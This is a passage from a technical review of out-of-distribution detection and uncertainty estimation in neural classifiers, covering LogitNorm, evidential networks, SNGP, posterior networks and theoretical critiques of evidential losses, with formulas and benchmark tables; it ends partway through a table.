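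This difference helps MSP because the logits are so small. With ten classes, MSP can be at most 0.35 for a logit vector of length 1.48 and at most 0.16 for one of length 0.49. For vectors as long as those of the cross-entropy network, the limit is practically 1 in both cases. MSP after LogitNorm is therefore partly a measure of magnitude, which may be why energy no longer has an advantage.

Making the logits small is not enough by itself. Wei and colleagues also trained a network with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the length of the logit vector. The average lengths fell to 1.90 on CIFAR-10 and 1.74 on house numbers, a ratio of only 1.1, and the AUROC of MSP dropped to 73.3. A plausible explanation is that cross-entropy and the penalty both act directly on length and push it towards the same value for all inputs, while LogitNorm lets length vary with how strongly the input activates the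 learned features. The experiments do not test this explanation, and the averages do not show how much the lengths for the two groups of images overlap.

LogitNorm makes a classifier's unadjusted probabilities less reliable. On CIFAR-10, its average confidence was far below its accuracy, giving a calibration error of 67%, compared with 3.2% for cross-entropy. Dividing all logits by a single temperature, fitted on held-out data, reduced the error to 0.4% for LogitNorm and 0.7% for cross-entropy.

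### Softmax as an evidential classifier

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, May 2026) connects evidential classifiers to ordinary ones by writing the evidential mapping as alpha_k = e_k + c, where the original method has c = 1. With exponential evidence and c = 0, this is Malinin and Gales's mapping, whose mean is the softmax output, so a softmax classifier is an evidential classifier with c = 0.

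With c = 0, there is no prior weight, and K/alpha_0 is no longer a belief mass. It can exceed 1; for the logits (1, −4, −4), it is 1.09. Hayta and colleagues treat it only as an inverse measure of concentration. If a network's logits average zero, K/alpha_0 is at most 1, because alpha_0, the sum of the exponentials of the logits, is at least K.

Their main result compares evidential losses that average over draws from the Dirichlet distribution with "plug-in" losses, which evaluate an ordinary loss at its mean. For smooth losses such as squared error, the difference between the two is at most proportional to 1/(alpha_0 + 1). For cross-entropy, if the correct class has a mean probability of at least δ, the difference is at most

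(1 + 1/δ) / alpha_0

Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example in which the precision is 50 and the favoured class has a mean probability of 0.82. If that class is correct, the bound is 0.044 and the actual difference is 0.002. With no evidence for any class, the precision is 10, the mean probability is 0.1, the bound is 1.1 and the actual difference is 0.53. The approximation is good when there is plenty of evidence for the correct class but poor when there is little, which is the condition an OOD detector is meant to detect.

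The bound also does not show that a softmax classifier's precision is meaningful. A plug-in loss depends only on the mean probabilities, and with c = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy, which ignores the offset. Hayta and colleagues therefore describe the concentration as a separate degree of freedom. For ordinary classifiers, any argument that the precision is usable must rely on weight decay and the learned features.

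Their experiments used recordings of 30 spoken words and tested selective prediction, in which a classifier withholds its most uncertain answers. They set each threshold so that 99.9% of the accepted answers were correct, then measured accepted correct answers as a percentage of all recordings. The averages over five training runs were:

| Training | Entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.4 | 62.0 |
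| Softmax with KL penalty | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential cross-entropy, no KL penalty | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential cross-entropy with KL penalty | 81.6 | 81.6 |

For the softmax classifier, entropy was far better than vacuity at picking out mistakes. The KL penalty closed most of this gap, and closed it completely for the evidential network. Some results varied widely between runs, especially those for vacuity without the penalty.

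All the test recordings came from the same 30 words as the training data, so the experiments do not measure OOD detection. A method that does poorly on them could still detect OOD inputs well. If a recording sounds like two of the known words, the logits for both can be high. The sum of exponentials is then large, as it should be for a familiar input, but the classifier still has a good chance of choosing the wrong word.

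## The case for tying evidence to distance from the training data

An ordinary classifier may give familiar inputs larger logits on average, but its training does not prevent even larger logits on inputs far from the training data. Most ReLU networks have such inputs in almost every direction. Some researchers therefore design networks whose evidence must fall as an input moves away from the training data.

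### Logits far from the data

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, and t is the distance it has travelled. The regions are convex, so a straight path cannot re-enter one that it has left. After finitely many crossings, the input stays in a single region, where each logit is

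z_k(t) = a_k t + c_k

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) explain in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* that if one slope a_k is larger than all the others, the top logit's lead grows without limit and MSP approaches 1.

The effect on evidence depends on the sign of the largest slope. If it is positive, exponential evidence grows exponentially with t, and vacuity falls at the same rate. ReLU and softplus evidence grow in proportion to t, so vacuity falls roughly as 1/t. With three classes, slopes of 1, 0 and −1, and no constants, the values are:

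| Distance t | MSP | Vacuity, exponential | Vacuity, ReLU | Vacuity, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.000000006 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.000 | practically 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If every slope is negative, the evidence for every class approaches zero and vacuity approaches 1, even though MSP may also approach 1. An evidential network could behave this way in some directions, but its loss does not require it to. An ordinary classifier trained with weight decay cannot, because its logits average nearly zero across classes for every input. Its slopes therefore also average nearly zero, so the largest is positive unless all are close to zero. If the largest is positive, moving far enough from the data eventually makes an input look more familiar by energy score than any training image.

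This result holds in the limit, and pixel values have a fixed range, so it does not prove that a photograph of a house number is far enough from the training data for the problem to appear. One small experiment suggests that the problem can appear closer to the data. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) trained a prior network on MNIST digits, with uniform noise as the outliers. They gave its last hidden layer only two units so that they could plot it as a plane. The network was confident in parts of the plane where no digits fell, even though it had trained on outliers.

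### What distance awareness means

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, a different team from the one that proposed the energy score, derive the need for distance from a worst-case argument. A model has learned nothing about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, so they assume that those labels could be as unfavourable as possible. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is then

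p(y | x) = P(in) × p_model(y | x) + P(out) × 1/K

P(in) is the probability that the input x comes from the training domain, and P(out) is 1 − P(in). The model should use its own prediction on familiar inputs and assign every class the same probability on unfamiliar ones. This result holds for both squared error and log loss.

To apply this rule, a network needs an estimate of P(in), which Liu, Lin and colleagues argue requires information about how far x is from the training data. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with that distance. The confidence of an ordinary output layer depends instead on how far x is from the boundaries between classes.

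The worst-case assumption is too pessimistic when an unfamiliar class resembles a familiar one. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in the journal version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They give the example of a pickup truck shown to a classifier whose training classes include trucks, where a non-uniform prediction is sensible.

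The 2020 definition of distance is also odd because a point in the empty gap between two clusters would count as close to the data. The definition averages the squared distance from x to the training examples, which in Euclidean space equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. The method avoids this problem by comparing x with individual examples.

### Keeping distances intact in the hidden layers

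The method is called SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. It changes both the hidden layers and the output layer of a classifier.

The change to the hidden layers is meant to keep different inputs from being mapped to nearly the same feature vector. It relies on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose each block's g multiplies the distance between any two points by at most α < 1. Two inputs a distance d apart are then between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart after one block, and between (1 − α)^L d and (1 + α)^L d apart after L blocks.

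SNGP limits the stretching with spectral normalisation. At each training step, it estimates the largest singular value λ of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If λ exceeds a chosen bound c, SNGP multiplies the matrix by c/λ.

The mathematical guarantee is weak in a deep network. With twelve blocks and α = 0.9, it allows distances to shrink by a factor of a trillion or grow by a factor of about 2,200. It also requires a tighter bound than the one used in the image experiments, where Liu, Lin and colleagues set c to 6 because smaller values hurt accuracy. They acknowledge that some other mechanism may be preserving distances in the image network.

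### A Gaussian process as the output layer

A Gaussian process makes predictions for a new input from its similarity to each training example. SNGP measures similarity between feature vectors as

s(x, x′) = exp(−||h(x) − h(x′)||² / 2)

This is 1 for identical feature vectors and about 0.000004 for vectors a distance of 5 apart. An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with one row and one column per training example, which is impractical for large datasets. SNGP therefore approximates the similarity with D random features, usually 1,024:

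Φ(x) = √(2/D) × cos(−W h(x) + b)

z_k(x) = Φ(x) · β_k

SNGP draws the entries of W from a standard normal distribution and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, then leaves both fixed. The product Φ(x) · Φ(x′) approximates s(x, x′). The network learns the weights β_k and its hidden layers together, using cross-entropy.

In the last pass through the training data, SNGP also estimates how uncertain those weights are:

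Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik (1 − p_ik) Φ(x_i) Φ(x_i)ᵀ

variance of z_k(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ Σ_k Φ(x)

Here p_ik is the probability of class k for training example i. The variance is small where the training data provide a lot of information about the weights and large elsewhere. SNGP predicts by averaging the softmax output over logits drawn with this mean and variance. Only this last step involves sampling, so the network runs once.

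In a Gaussian process, each logit is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

z_k(x) = Σ_i v_ik × s(x, x_i)

The weights v_ik are fixed after training. Far from the data, every similarity approaches zero, so every logit does too, and its variance rises to its maximum. The random features only approximate this behavior. With 1,024 of them, the computed similarity of two distant points typically differs from zero by about 0.03. But the logits can no longer grow without limit, because a cosine is at most 1. Φ(x) therefore has length at most √2, and no logit can exceed √2 times the length of β_k.

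This bound holds without spectral normalisation, but layer normalisation can prevent the return to zero. In the 2020 experiments, Liu, Lin and colleagues applied layer normalisation to the feature vectors before the Gaussian process layer, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Along the ray described earlier, a ReLU network's features grow in proportion to t, and normalisation cancels that growth. The normalised features approach a fixed point, which need not be far from the training data, so the logits approach fixed values that are bounded but not necessarily zero.

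### The Dempster–Shafer score

To detect OOD inputs, Liu, Lin and colleagues use what they call the Dempster–Shafer metric:

u(x) = K / (K + Σ exp(z_k(x)))

This is vacuity with exponential evidence, so it ranks inputs as the energy score does and equals one half when every logit is zero.

They prefer this score to MSP because MSP discards the size of the logits, which reflects distance from the data in a distance-aware network. The argument therefore depends on the output layer. In an ordinary network, the same formula may only measure how far an input is from the class boundaries.

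The journal version provides some support for this choice. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the OOD inputs, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.960 with MSP and 0.984 with the Dempster–Shafer score.

### What the experiments found

Liu, Lin and colleagues first tested SNGP on artificial data with two classes of points in a plane and a separate cluster left out of training. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain along the boundary between the classes but confident about the left-out cluster. The uncertainty of a network with only the Gaussian process layer also followed the class boundary too closely. SNGP was uncertain everywhere away from the data, much like an exact Gaussian process.

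The gains were less clear on photographs. The table below shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over ten training runs. The 2020 experiments used the Dempster–Shafer score and AUPR, while the main 2022 results used MSP and AUROC, so the numbers can be compared only within each year.

| Network | 2020 AUPR, SVHN | 2020 AUPR, CIFAR-100 | 2022 AUROC, SVHN | 2022 AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
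| Plain | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.947 | 0.914 |

In 2020, SNGP beat the ensemble on both test sets and took about a sixth of the time per image. However, its very large lead over the plain network on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, looks unreliable. SVHN's test set is much larger than CIFAR-10's, so random guessing would score about 0.72 if SVHN were the positive class, and the plain network barely beat that. Adding dropout alone raised the plain network's score to 0.971. SNGP's lead on CIFAR-100, 0.905 against 0.835, is probably a better guide to how much it improved on the plain network.

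The 2022 gains are smaller. SNGP led the plain network by 0.014 on house numbers and by 0.009 on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble did better than either. Spectral normalisation added nothing on its own, and the Gaussian process layer performed about as well without it, so this benchmark gave no evidence that preserving distances in the hidden layers was important.

In the 2022 results for CIFAR-100 classifiers, the AUROC for detecting house numbers as OOD was 0.799 for the plain network, 0.835 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.846 for SNGP. The difference between the Gaussian process layer and SNGP was smaller than the variation between runs. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the plain network scored 0.795 and SNGP 0.798, so SNGP barely helped with inputs close to the training data.

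Liu, Padhy and colleagues also trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image. This had a larger effect on near inputs than SNGP did, raising a plain CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.893 to 0.923. They argue that such training also improves distance awareness, because it teaches the network which changes to an image do not matter.

SNGP did better on text, where the task was to recognise requests that a chatbot's 150 services did not cover. Plain BERT, a pretrained language model, had an AUROC of 0.897. Spectral normalisation alone raised it to 0.922, the Gaussian process layer alone to 0.941, and the two together to 0.969, slightly above an ensemble's 0.964. The researchers normalised only one layer near the output because they found that BERT's pretraining already preserved distances well.

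Both parts also helped to detect DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, though the task remained difficult. The classifier was trained on ten classes of bacteria, and the test included sixty others, with the two groups split by year of discovery. AUROC was 0.640 for the plain network, 0.658 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.654 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.672 with both.

### A fixed budget of evidence

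Charpentier and colleagues prevent unlimited evidence in another way. Their posterior network has an encoder that compresses each input x into a short vector z, called its latent vector. For each class, a normalising flow then estimates how densely the training examples are packed around z. A normalising flow is a learned, invertible transformation of a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and its density always integrates to one. The concentration parameters are

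alpha_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k)

where N_k is the number of training examples of class k. The second term is the evidence, which Charpentier and colleagues call a pseudo-count.

Since each density integrates to one, the evidence for class k integrates to N_k over the latent space. The total for all classes is N, the size of the training set, which Charpentier and colleagues call a certainty budget. If the network assigns more evidence to one region, less remains for the others. Prior networks have no such limit, so their evidence can be high almost everywhere.

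For example, a classifier might have ten classes with 5,000 training examples each. An input whose latent vector has a density of 0.01 under one class and almost zero under the others would get 50 units of evidence and a vacuity of 10/60 = 0.17. If the density under that class were 0.000001, the input would get 0.005 units and a vacuity of 0.9995. Vacuity approaches 1 far from the data, rather than the one half that zero logits give in SNGP.

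A posterior network can also represent an ambiguous but familiar input, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 0 or a 6, by mapping it to a region where both classes have high density.

The network is trained without outliers. Its loss is the average cross-entropy that Sensoy and colleagues considered, minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet distribution's entropy. Raising the density around training examples lowers the cross-entropy, and because the density's total is fixed, it must fall elsewhere.

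A pseudo-count is less precise than its name implies, because it is computed from a density, which is a count per unit of volume and so depends on the scale of the latent space. Doubling every coordinate of a six-dimensional latent vector divides the density by 64. The 50 units in the example become 0.78, and vacuity rises from 0.17 to 0.93, although the data have not changed. The rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged but alters what a given vacuity value means.

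### Separating density from classification

Later methods estimate density separately from the evidence. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, combine a density estimate with the output of an evidential network. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, go further and use an ordinary classifier for the class probabilities:

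alpha_k = 1 + n × p(x) × P(k | x)

Here n is the number of training examples, p(x) is the estimated density and P(k | x) is the classifier's probability for class k. The expected number of training examples of class k in a small region around x is proportional to the product of these three terms. By Bayes' rule, this is the same quantity that a posterior network estimates, but here the classifier and the density estimator can be trained separately, and the classifier doesn't have to be a neural network.

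For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues trained a large image network with spectral normalisation, then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class. They compared it with earlier methods over four runs:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 81.7% | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Density-aware evidential network | 88.8% | 0.832 | 0.861 |
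| Re-EDL | 89.4% | 0.860 | 0.910 |
| Ensemble of five plain networks | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 |

The new method, using a single network, came close to the ensemble. Its lead over the first three methods is harder to interpret because those used their own, less accurate networks, so better features could explain much of the difference. Re-EDL, which drops the variance and KL terms from the evidential method, also beat the density-aware network here, even though it doesn't estimate density.

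On MNIST, where the networks were all similarly accurate, density had a clearer advantage. With handwritten Japanese characters as the OOD inputs, AUROC was 0.960 for the posterior network, 0.991 for Re-EDL, 0.999 for the density-aware method and 0.9997 for density-informed pseudo-counts. The last two scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that they barely distinguish the methods.

An ablation shows where the new method's OOD signal comes from. Without the density estimate, AUROC fell to about 0.50 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Without the classifier, accuracy fell to 10%, but AUROC did not change at all. The formula explains why. The class probabilities sum to one, so the precision is

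alpha_0 = K + n × p(x)

and vacuity depends on the density alone. The method is therefore a density detector expressed as a Dirichlet distribution, and the size of the classifier's logits plays no part in its ranking.

The Dirichlet formula improves the predicted probabilities on OOD images because low density moves the mean towards 1/K, the uniform prediction. Carlotti and colleagues measured the squared difference between each prediction on an OOD image and a uniform prediction. Including the density reduced this difference from 0.69 to 0.33 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.64 to 0.10 on house numbers.

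The strength of that pull depends on an arbitrary scale. The raw densities are so small that a computer would round them to zero, so Carlotti and colleagues standardise the log density, subtracting its mean on the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. A CIFAR-10 image with average log density then has a density of 1 and gets 40,000 units of evidence, one for every training image. The evidence falls to the prior weight of 10 only when the log density is 8.3 standard deviations below average. Multiplying the density by 10 left AUROC unchanged, as it must, but made predictions on CIFAR-100 images noticeably more confident.

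### When different inputs get the same features

If a network maps a familiar image and an unfamiliar one to the same feature vector, no score computed from that vector can distinguish the two images. Researchers call this feature collapse. Training a classifier risks this because the network can ignore any detail that doesn't help separate the known classes. A network trained only to distinguish dogs from trucks might give a wolf the same features as a dog.

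The certainty budget of a posterior network does not prevent this, because it limits the total evidence over the latent space, not over all possible images. The encoder could map every image of a house number to a dense region without exceeding the budget. Charpentier and colleagues use few latent dimensions because density is hard to estimate in many, but having fewer dimensions also makes it easier for different images to overlap. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the posterior network's poor results to the learned latent space, though the network's low accuracy may have contributed.

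Estimating density directly from pixels avoids the encoder and the collapse. Carlotti and colleagues did this for MNIST and achieved near-perfect detection. However, Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier findings that generative models trained on the raw pixels of more complex images sometimes fail to tell in-distribution from OOD data. The density of the joint energy-based model described earlier had the same weakness.

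Spectral normalisation is meant to reduce collapse but cannot rule it out. An image network usually turns thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, so it must lose some information. Liu, Padhy and colleagues add that strict preservation would be undesirable because it would limit what the network can learn. Distance between raw inputs can also be a poor guide to meaning. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's text but can reverse its meaning, while noise can change many pixels without changing what a photograph shows.

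The 2022 ablation could mean that collapse is not a serious problem for CIFAR-10 classifiers, or that spectral normalisation with a bound of 6 does little to prevent it. Measuring distances between feature vectors for familiar and unfamiliar images could distinguish these explanations, but AUROC alone cannot.

### Cost and tuning

SNGP is slower than a plain network but much faster than an ensemble. In the 2020 experiments, a CIFAR-10 image took 3.9 milliseconds with the plain network, 6.3 with SNGP and 38.1 with the ensemble of ten. For BERT, the times per sentence were 10.4, 17.4 and 84.5 milliseconds.

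The norm bound c needs tuning for each architecture. If it is too small, the blocks can do little more than copy their inputs, and if it is too large, distances are no longer preserved. Liu, Lin and colleagues recommend trying several values and keeping the smallest one that does not reduce accuracy, which gave 6 for their image network and 0.95 for BERT. This search needs no OOD examples. They also changed the learning rate and training length, and found that the results depended little on the number of random features or the scale of the similarity function.

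Density methods become computationally demanding when there are many classes. A posterior network needs a separate density for each class. The CIFAR-10 version of Carlotti and colleagues' method fits a full covariance matrix for every class, although they present using a single density for all inputs as an advantage of their method. With 640 features, each matrix has about 205,000 distinct entries, so a thousand classes would need about 205 million. Liu, Padhy and colleagues consider several related methods too computationally demanding for ImageNet, where SNGP's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the plain network's.

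Density estimates also need enough data. Carlotti and colleagues trained a classifier to tell galaxies from quasars by their light spectra and used stars as the OOD inputs. Their method matched an ensemble's accuracy of 89.3%, but its AUROC was 0.679, while the ensemble's was 0.743. They attribute the modest scores partly to the small effective training set and partly to features that stars share with galaxies and quasars.

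## The case against reading evidence as ignorance

Designers of the methods described so far usually treat a lack of evidence as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. Critics dispute this interpretation. They argue mathematically that a network cannot learn how uncertain to be from labels alone, and that several popular losses fix the precision on familiar inputs before training starts. They also use experiments to argue, among other things, that classifiers are the wrong tool for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

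### What labels can teach

A classifier can learn probabilities from labels if its average loss is lowest when its forecast equals the true probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. A forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.21, while 0.5 and 0.9 both have an average loss of 0.25. Statisticians call losses with this property, including squared error and cross-entropy, proper scoring rules.

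An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, so its loss would have to reward an accurate spread as well as an accurate mean. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that the data contain nothing to compare that spread with. Each input has one true set of class probabilities, and each label is drawn according to them. The spread describes the learner's uncertainty about those probabilities, and no training set contains samples of that uncertainty.

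Consider two people forecasting a coin toss. One has tossed the coin about 2,000 times and is almost sure that it is fair, which corresponds to Dirichlet parameters of (1000, 1000). The other has never seen the coin and considers every bias equally likely, which corresponds to (1, 1). If either of them reports a distribution R, the loss that person should expect is

m_heads × L(R, heads) + m_tails × L(R, tails)

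where m_heads and m_tails are the mean probabilities under the person's own beliefs. Both people have means of 0.5, so they expect the same loss from any given report. If (1000, 1000) is the best report for the first person, it is also the best report for the second. No loss that compares a report with a single label can make both of them strictly prefer to be honest.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, define expected loss in this way and try to prove the stronger claim that, for two broad families of loss, an honest report is sometimes worse than a dishonest one. The theorem is false as stated for the first family, which contains continuous losses that are always lower for the distribution with the higher mean probability for the correct class. In binary classification, the squared error of the mean meets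 this condition, and an honest report always minimises its expected value. Every other distribution with the same mean also minimises it, so this loss still gives no reason to report the right precision.

The second class contains losses that meet a technical condition and sometimes favour a flatter distribution, as a penalty towards the uniform distribution can. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions are not exhaustive. The simpler argument about the two forecasters covers every loss that compares a report with one label.

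### What the usual losses reward

Many evidential losses average an ordinary loss over draws from the Dirichlet distribution. For squared error and cross-entropy, that average is lowest when the distribution puts all its mass on a single point. A learner that has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses therefore minimizes the loss by putting all its mass on 0.7, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Bengs and colleagues prove that a single point is optimal for any convex loss.

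To prevent this, evidential methods add a penalty, often λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution. Bengs and colleagues require that average uncertainty fall as the data grow and vanish with unlimited data. They argue that a small λ violates the first requirement and a large λ violates the second.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in both proofs, which treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the claim about small λ no longer holds and the claim about large λ becomes stronger. A single point has an infinite penalty, so if the loss applies the penalty to every example, uncertainty cannot vanish for any positive λ.

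A simulation in the 2022 paper seems to contradict this. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for a uniform distribution. This is probably because the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole sample, as Bayesian inference does with a prior. The entropy was 8.189 bits for λ = 1 with 100 tosses and 8.190 bits for λ = 10 with 1,000 tosses, as a single penalty would produce. An evidential loss repeats the penalty for every example, so the penalty grows as fast as the data. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about evidential networks, and this part of the case rests on the mathematics.

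### A precision chosen before training

Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what several of these losses aim for. The variational loss is the simplest case. It adds the KL penalty to the average cross-entropy over draws from the Dirichlet distribution:

L = E[−ln p_y] + λ × KL(Dir(alpha) || Dir(1, …, 1))

Here y is the label. The flat Dirichlet distribution has a constant density, so the two terms combine into a single divergence:

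L = λ × KL(Dir(alpha) || Dir(target)) + constant

The target's density is proportional to p_y^(1/λ). This is a Dirichlet density with a parameter of 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. The divergence is lowest when the two distributions are the same, so the best precision for an input that always has the label y is

alpha_0 = K + 1/λ

and its vacuity is K/(K + 1/λ). With ten classes, the optimum has these values:

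| λ | Precision | Vacuity | Mean for the labelled class | Data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

The formula does not include the number of training examples. With λ = 0.1, vacuity is 0.5 whether the training set contains a thousand photographs of cats or a billion. Changing λ to 0.01 lowers vacuity to 0.09, even with the same training set. The last column shows the average entropy of draws from the distribution. This should be zero for an input whose label never varies, but it also depends on λ.

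We can also read the table's targets in terms of the die of unknown bias. Starting from a flat distribution, Bayes' rule would give the λ = 1 target after one roll and the λ = 0.01 target after a hundred rolls with the same result. So λ sets how many observations each label counts for, and these counts never accumulate from one example to the next.

If the label varies, the target parameters become 1 + η_k/λ, where η_k is the true probability of class k, and they still sum to K + 1/λ. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every familiar input the same vacuity, whether clear or ambiguous, common or rare. Malinin and Gales's target of (51, 51) for an evenly ambiguous input follows the same formula, with 1/λ equal to 100.

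Shen and colleagues show that the losses of several methods are special cases of one objective:

L = E_in[D(Dir(1 + ν × onehot(y)), Dir(alpha(x)))] + γ × E_out[D(Dir(1, …, 1), Dir(alpha(x)))]

D is the forward or reverse KL divergence, onehot(y) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, ν is the evidence that the target adds for the label, and γ is the weight on outliers. Prior networks use a positive γ, with forward KL in the 2018 version and reverse KL in the 2019 version. Reverse KL with γ = 0 and ν = 1/λ gives both the variational loss and the posterior network loss, although the two come from different principles.

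The result assumes unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum. It also applies only to inputs that the training source can produce. When γ is 0, the objective sets no target for other inputs.

Sensoy and colleagues' loss fits the framework only in a modified form that penalises all evidence. Their original penalty exempts evidence for the correct class, so for an input that always has the same label, the loss keeps falling as evidence for that label grows. The optimal vacuity still does not depend on the amount of data, but it is zero instead of a fixed positive value. Training therefore pushes the model towards unlimited confidence even if the training set contains only one such input.

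### What an honest spread would represent

The critics also need to say what a faithful distribution would look like. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose as a reference the distribution of predictions one would get by drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary classifier on each. For a single photograph, each classifier would give a probability for "cat". The spread of these probabilities shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it should usually narrow as the training sets grow. Jürgens and colleagues present this reference as a pragmatic choice, since they do not expect a definitive answer to how to represent epistemic uncertainty.

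Jürgens and colleagues compare the reference distribution with the distributions that two kinds of evidential loss produce. An "inner" loss, like the plug-in losses of Hayta and colleagues, depends only on the mean of the distribution, so it leaves the precision undetermined unless a penalty is added. An "outer" loss averages over draws from the distribution, and without a penalty its optimum puts all the probability on a single point. When a penalty is added, they prove that the optimum differs from the reference for some positive penalty weight λ.

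That last result is weak because it leaves open whether a well-chosen λ would match the reference. Shen and colleagues' formula makes a match much less plausible for the losses it covers. At the optimum of those losses, all familiar inputs have the same precision, while the reference spread depends on the input and the size of the training set, so a single λ might match the reference for some inputs at one sample size, but not in general. Jürgens and colleagues also ran experiments with one-dimensional inputs, and concluded from the theory and experiments that evidential methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

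### Evidence from trained networks

Real networks do not reach the theoretical optimum, so the theorem alone cannot show how they behave. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on datasets of increasing size and measured mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy improved, but mutual information stayed almost constant. When they changed λ instead, the networks' estimates of data uncertainty changed, and both results match the theory.

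For CIFAR-10 classifiers with λ between 0.1 and 0.0001, smaller values consistently gave higher average AUROC on four OOD datasets. At λ = 0.0001, the target vacuity for a familiar image is only 0.001. The best detectors therefore had the most extreme targets, and those targets did not depend on how much the network had learned.

Shen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target, and got similar detection results. This suggests that the exact form of the loss matters less than having a target with large evidence for familiar inputs.

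They conclude from this that evidential networks are best understood as energy-based OOD detectors. A prior network is trained to make its precision, the sum used to compute the energy score, large on familiar inputs and close to K on outliers. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning penalty does almost the same thing with two energy thresholds. The comparison is less convincing for methods trained without outliers, because their losses contain no term that lowers evidence on unfamiliar inputs.

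### When a ranking is enough

Evidential scores may still be good at detection. Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection needs only relative uncertainty, and that most authors who use evidential scores for such tasks do not interpret them further. A score can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones without measuring what a model would learn from more data. Shen and colleagues accept this and still recommend evidential networks as efficient detectors.

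Accepting this defence means giving up the belief-mass interpretation. Suppose a hospital rejects any scan with a vacuity above 0.3. If its ten-class network reached the optimum of the variational loss, the hospital would reject every familiar scan if λ were 0.1 and accept every one if λ were 0.01. It could use held-out scans to set the threshold instead, but vacuity would then be an ordinary score whose value has no meaning by itself.

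The defence also does not explain the ranking. In networks trained without outliers, any useful difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs must come from the learned features, the network's architecture or incomplete training. Experiments on each kind of network are needed to determine whether this difference appears.

### Training on disagreement between models

Shen and colleagues propose a fix, bootstrap distillation, that gives the network the information that labels lack. They train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of the classifiers' predictions. The argument about the two forecasters does not apply to this network because it learns from lists of probabilities. Older distillation methods work the same way but get their spread from different random starting weights or from dropout.

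With bootstrap distillation, measured uncertainty fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew. Only one network has to run at test time, but training takes a lot of compute, and detection improved as the number of classifiers rose from 5 to 100. Shen and colleagues leave a full theoretical analysis to future work.

These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 classifiers scored by mutual information, averaged over five runs:

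| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL prior network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
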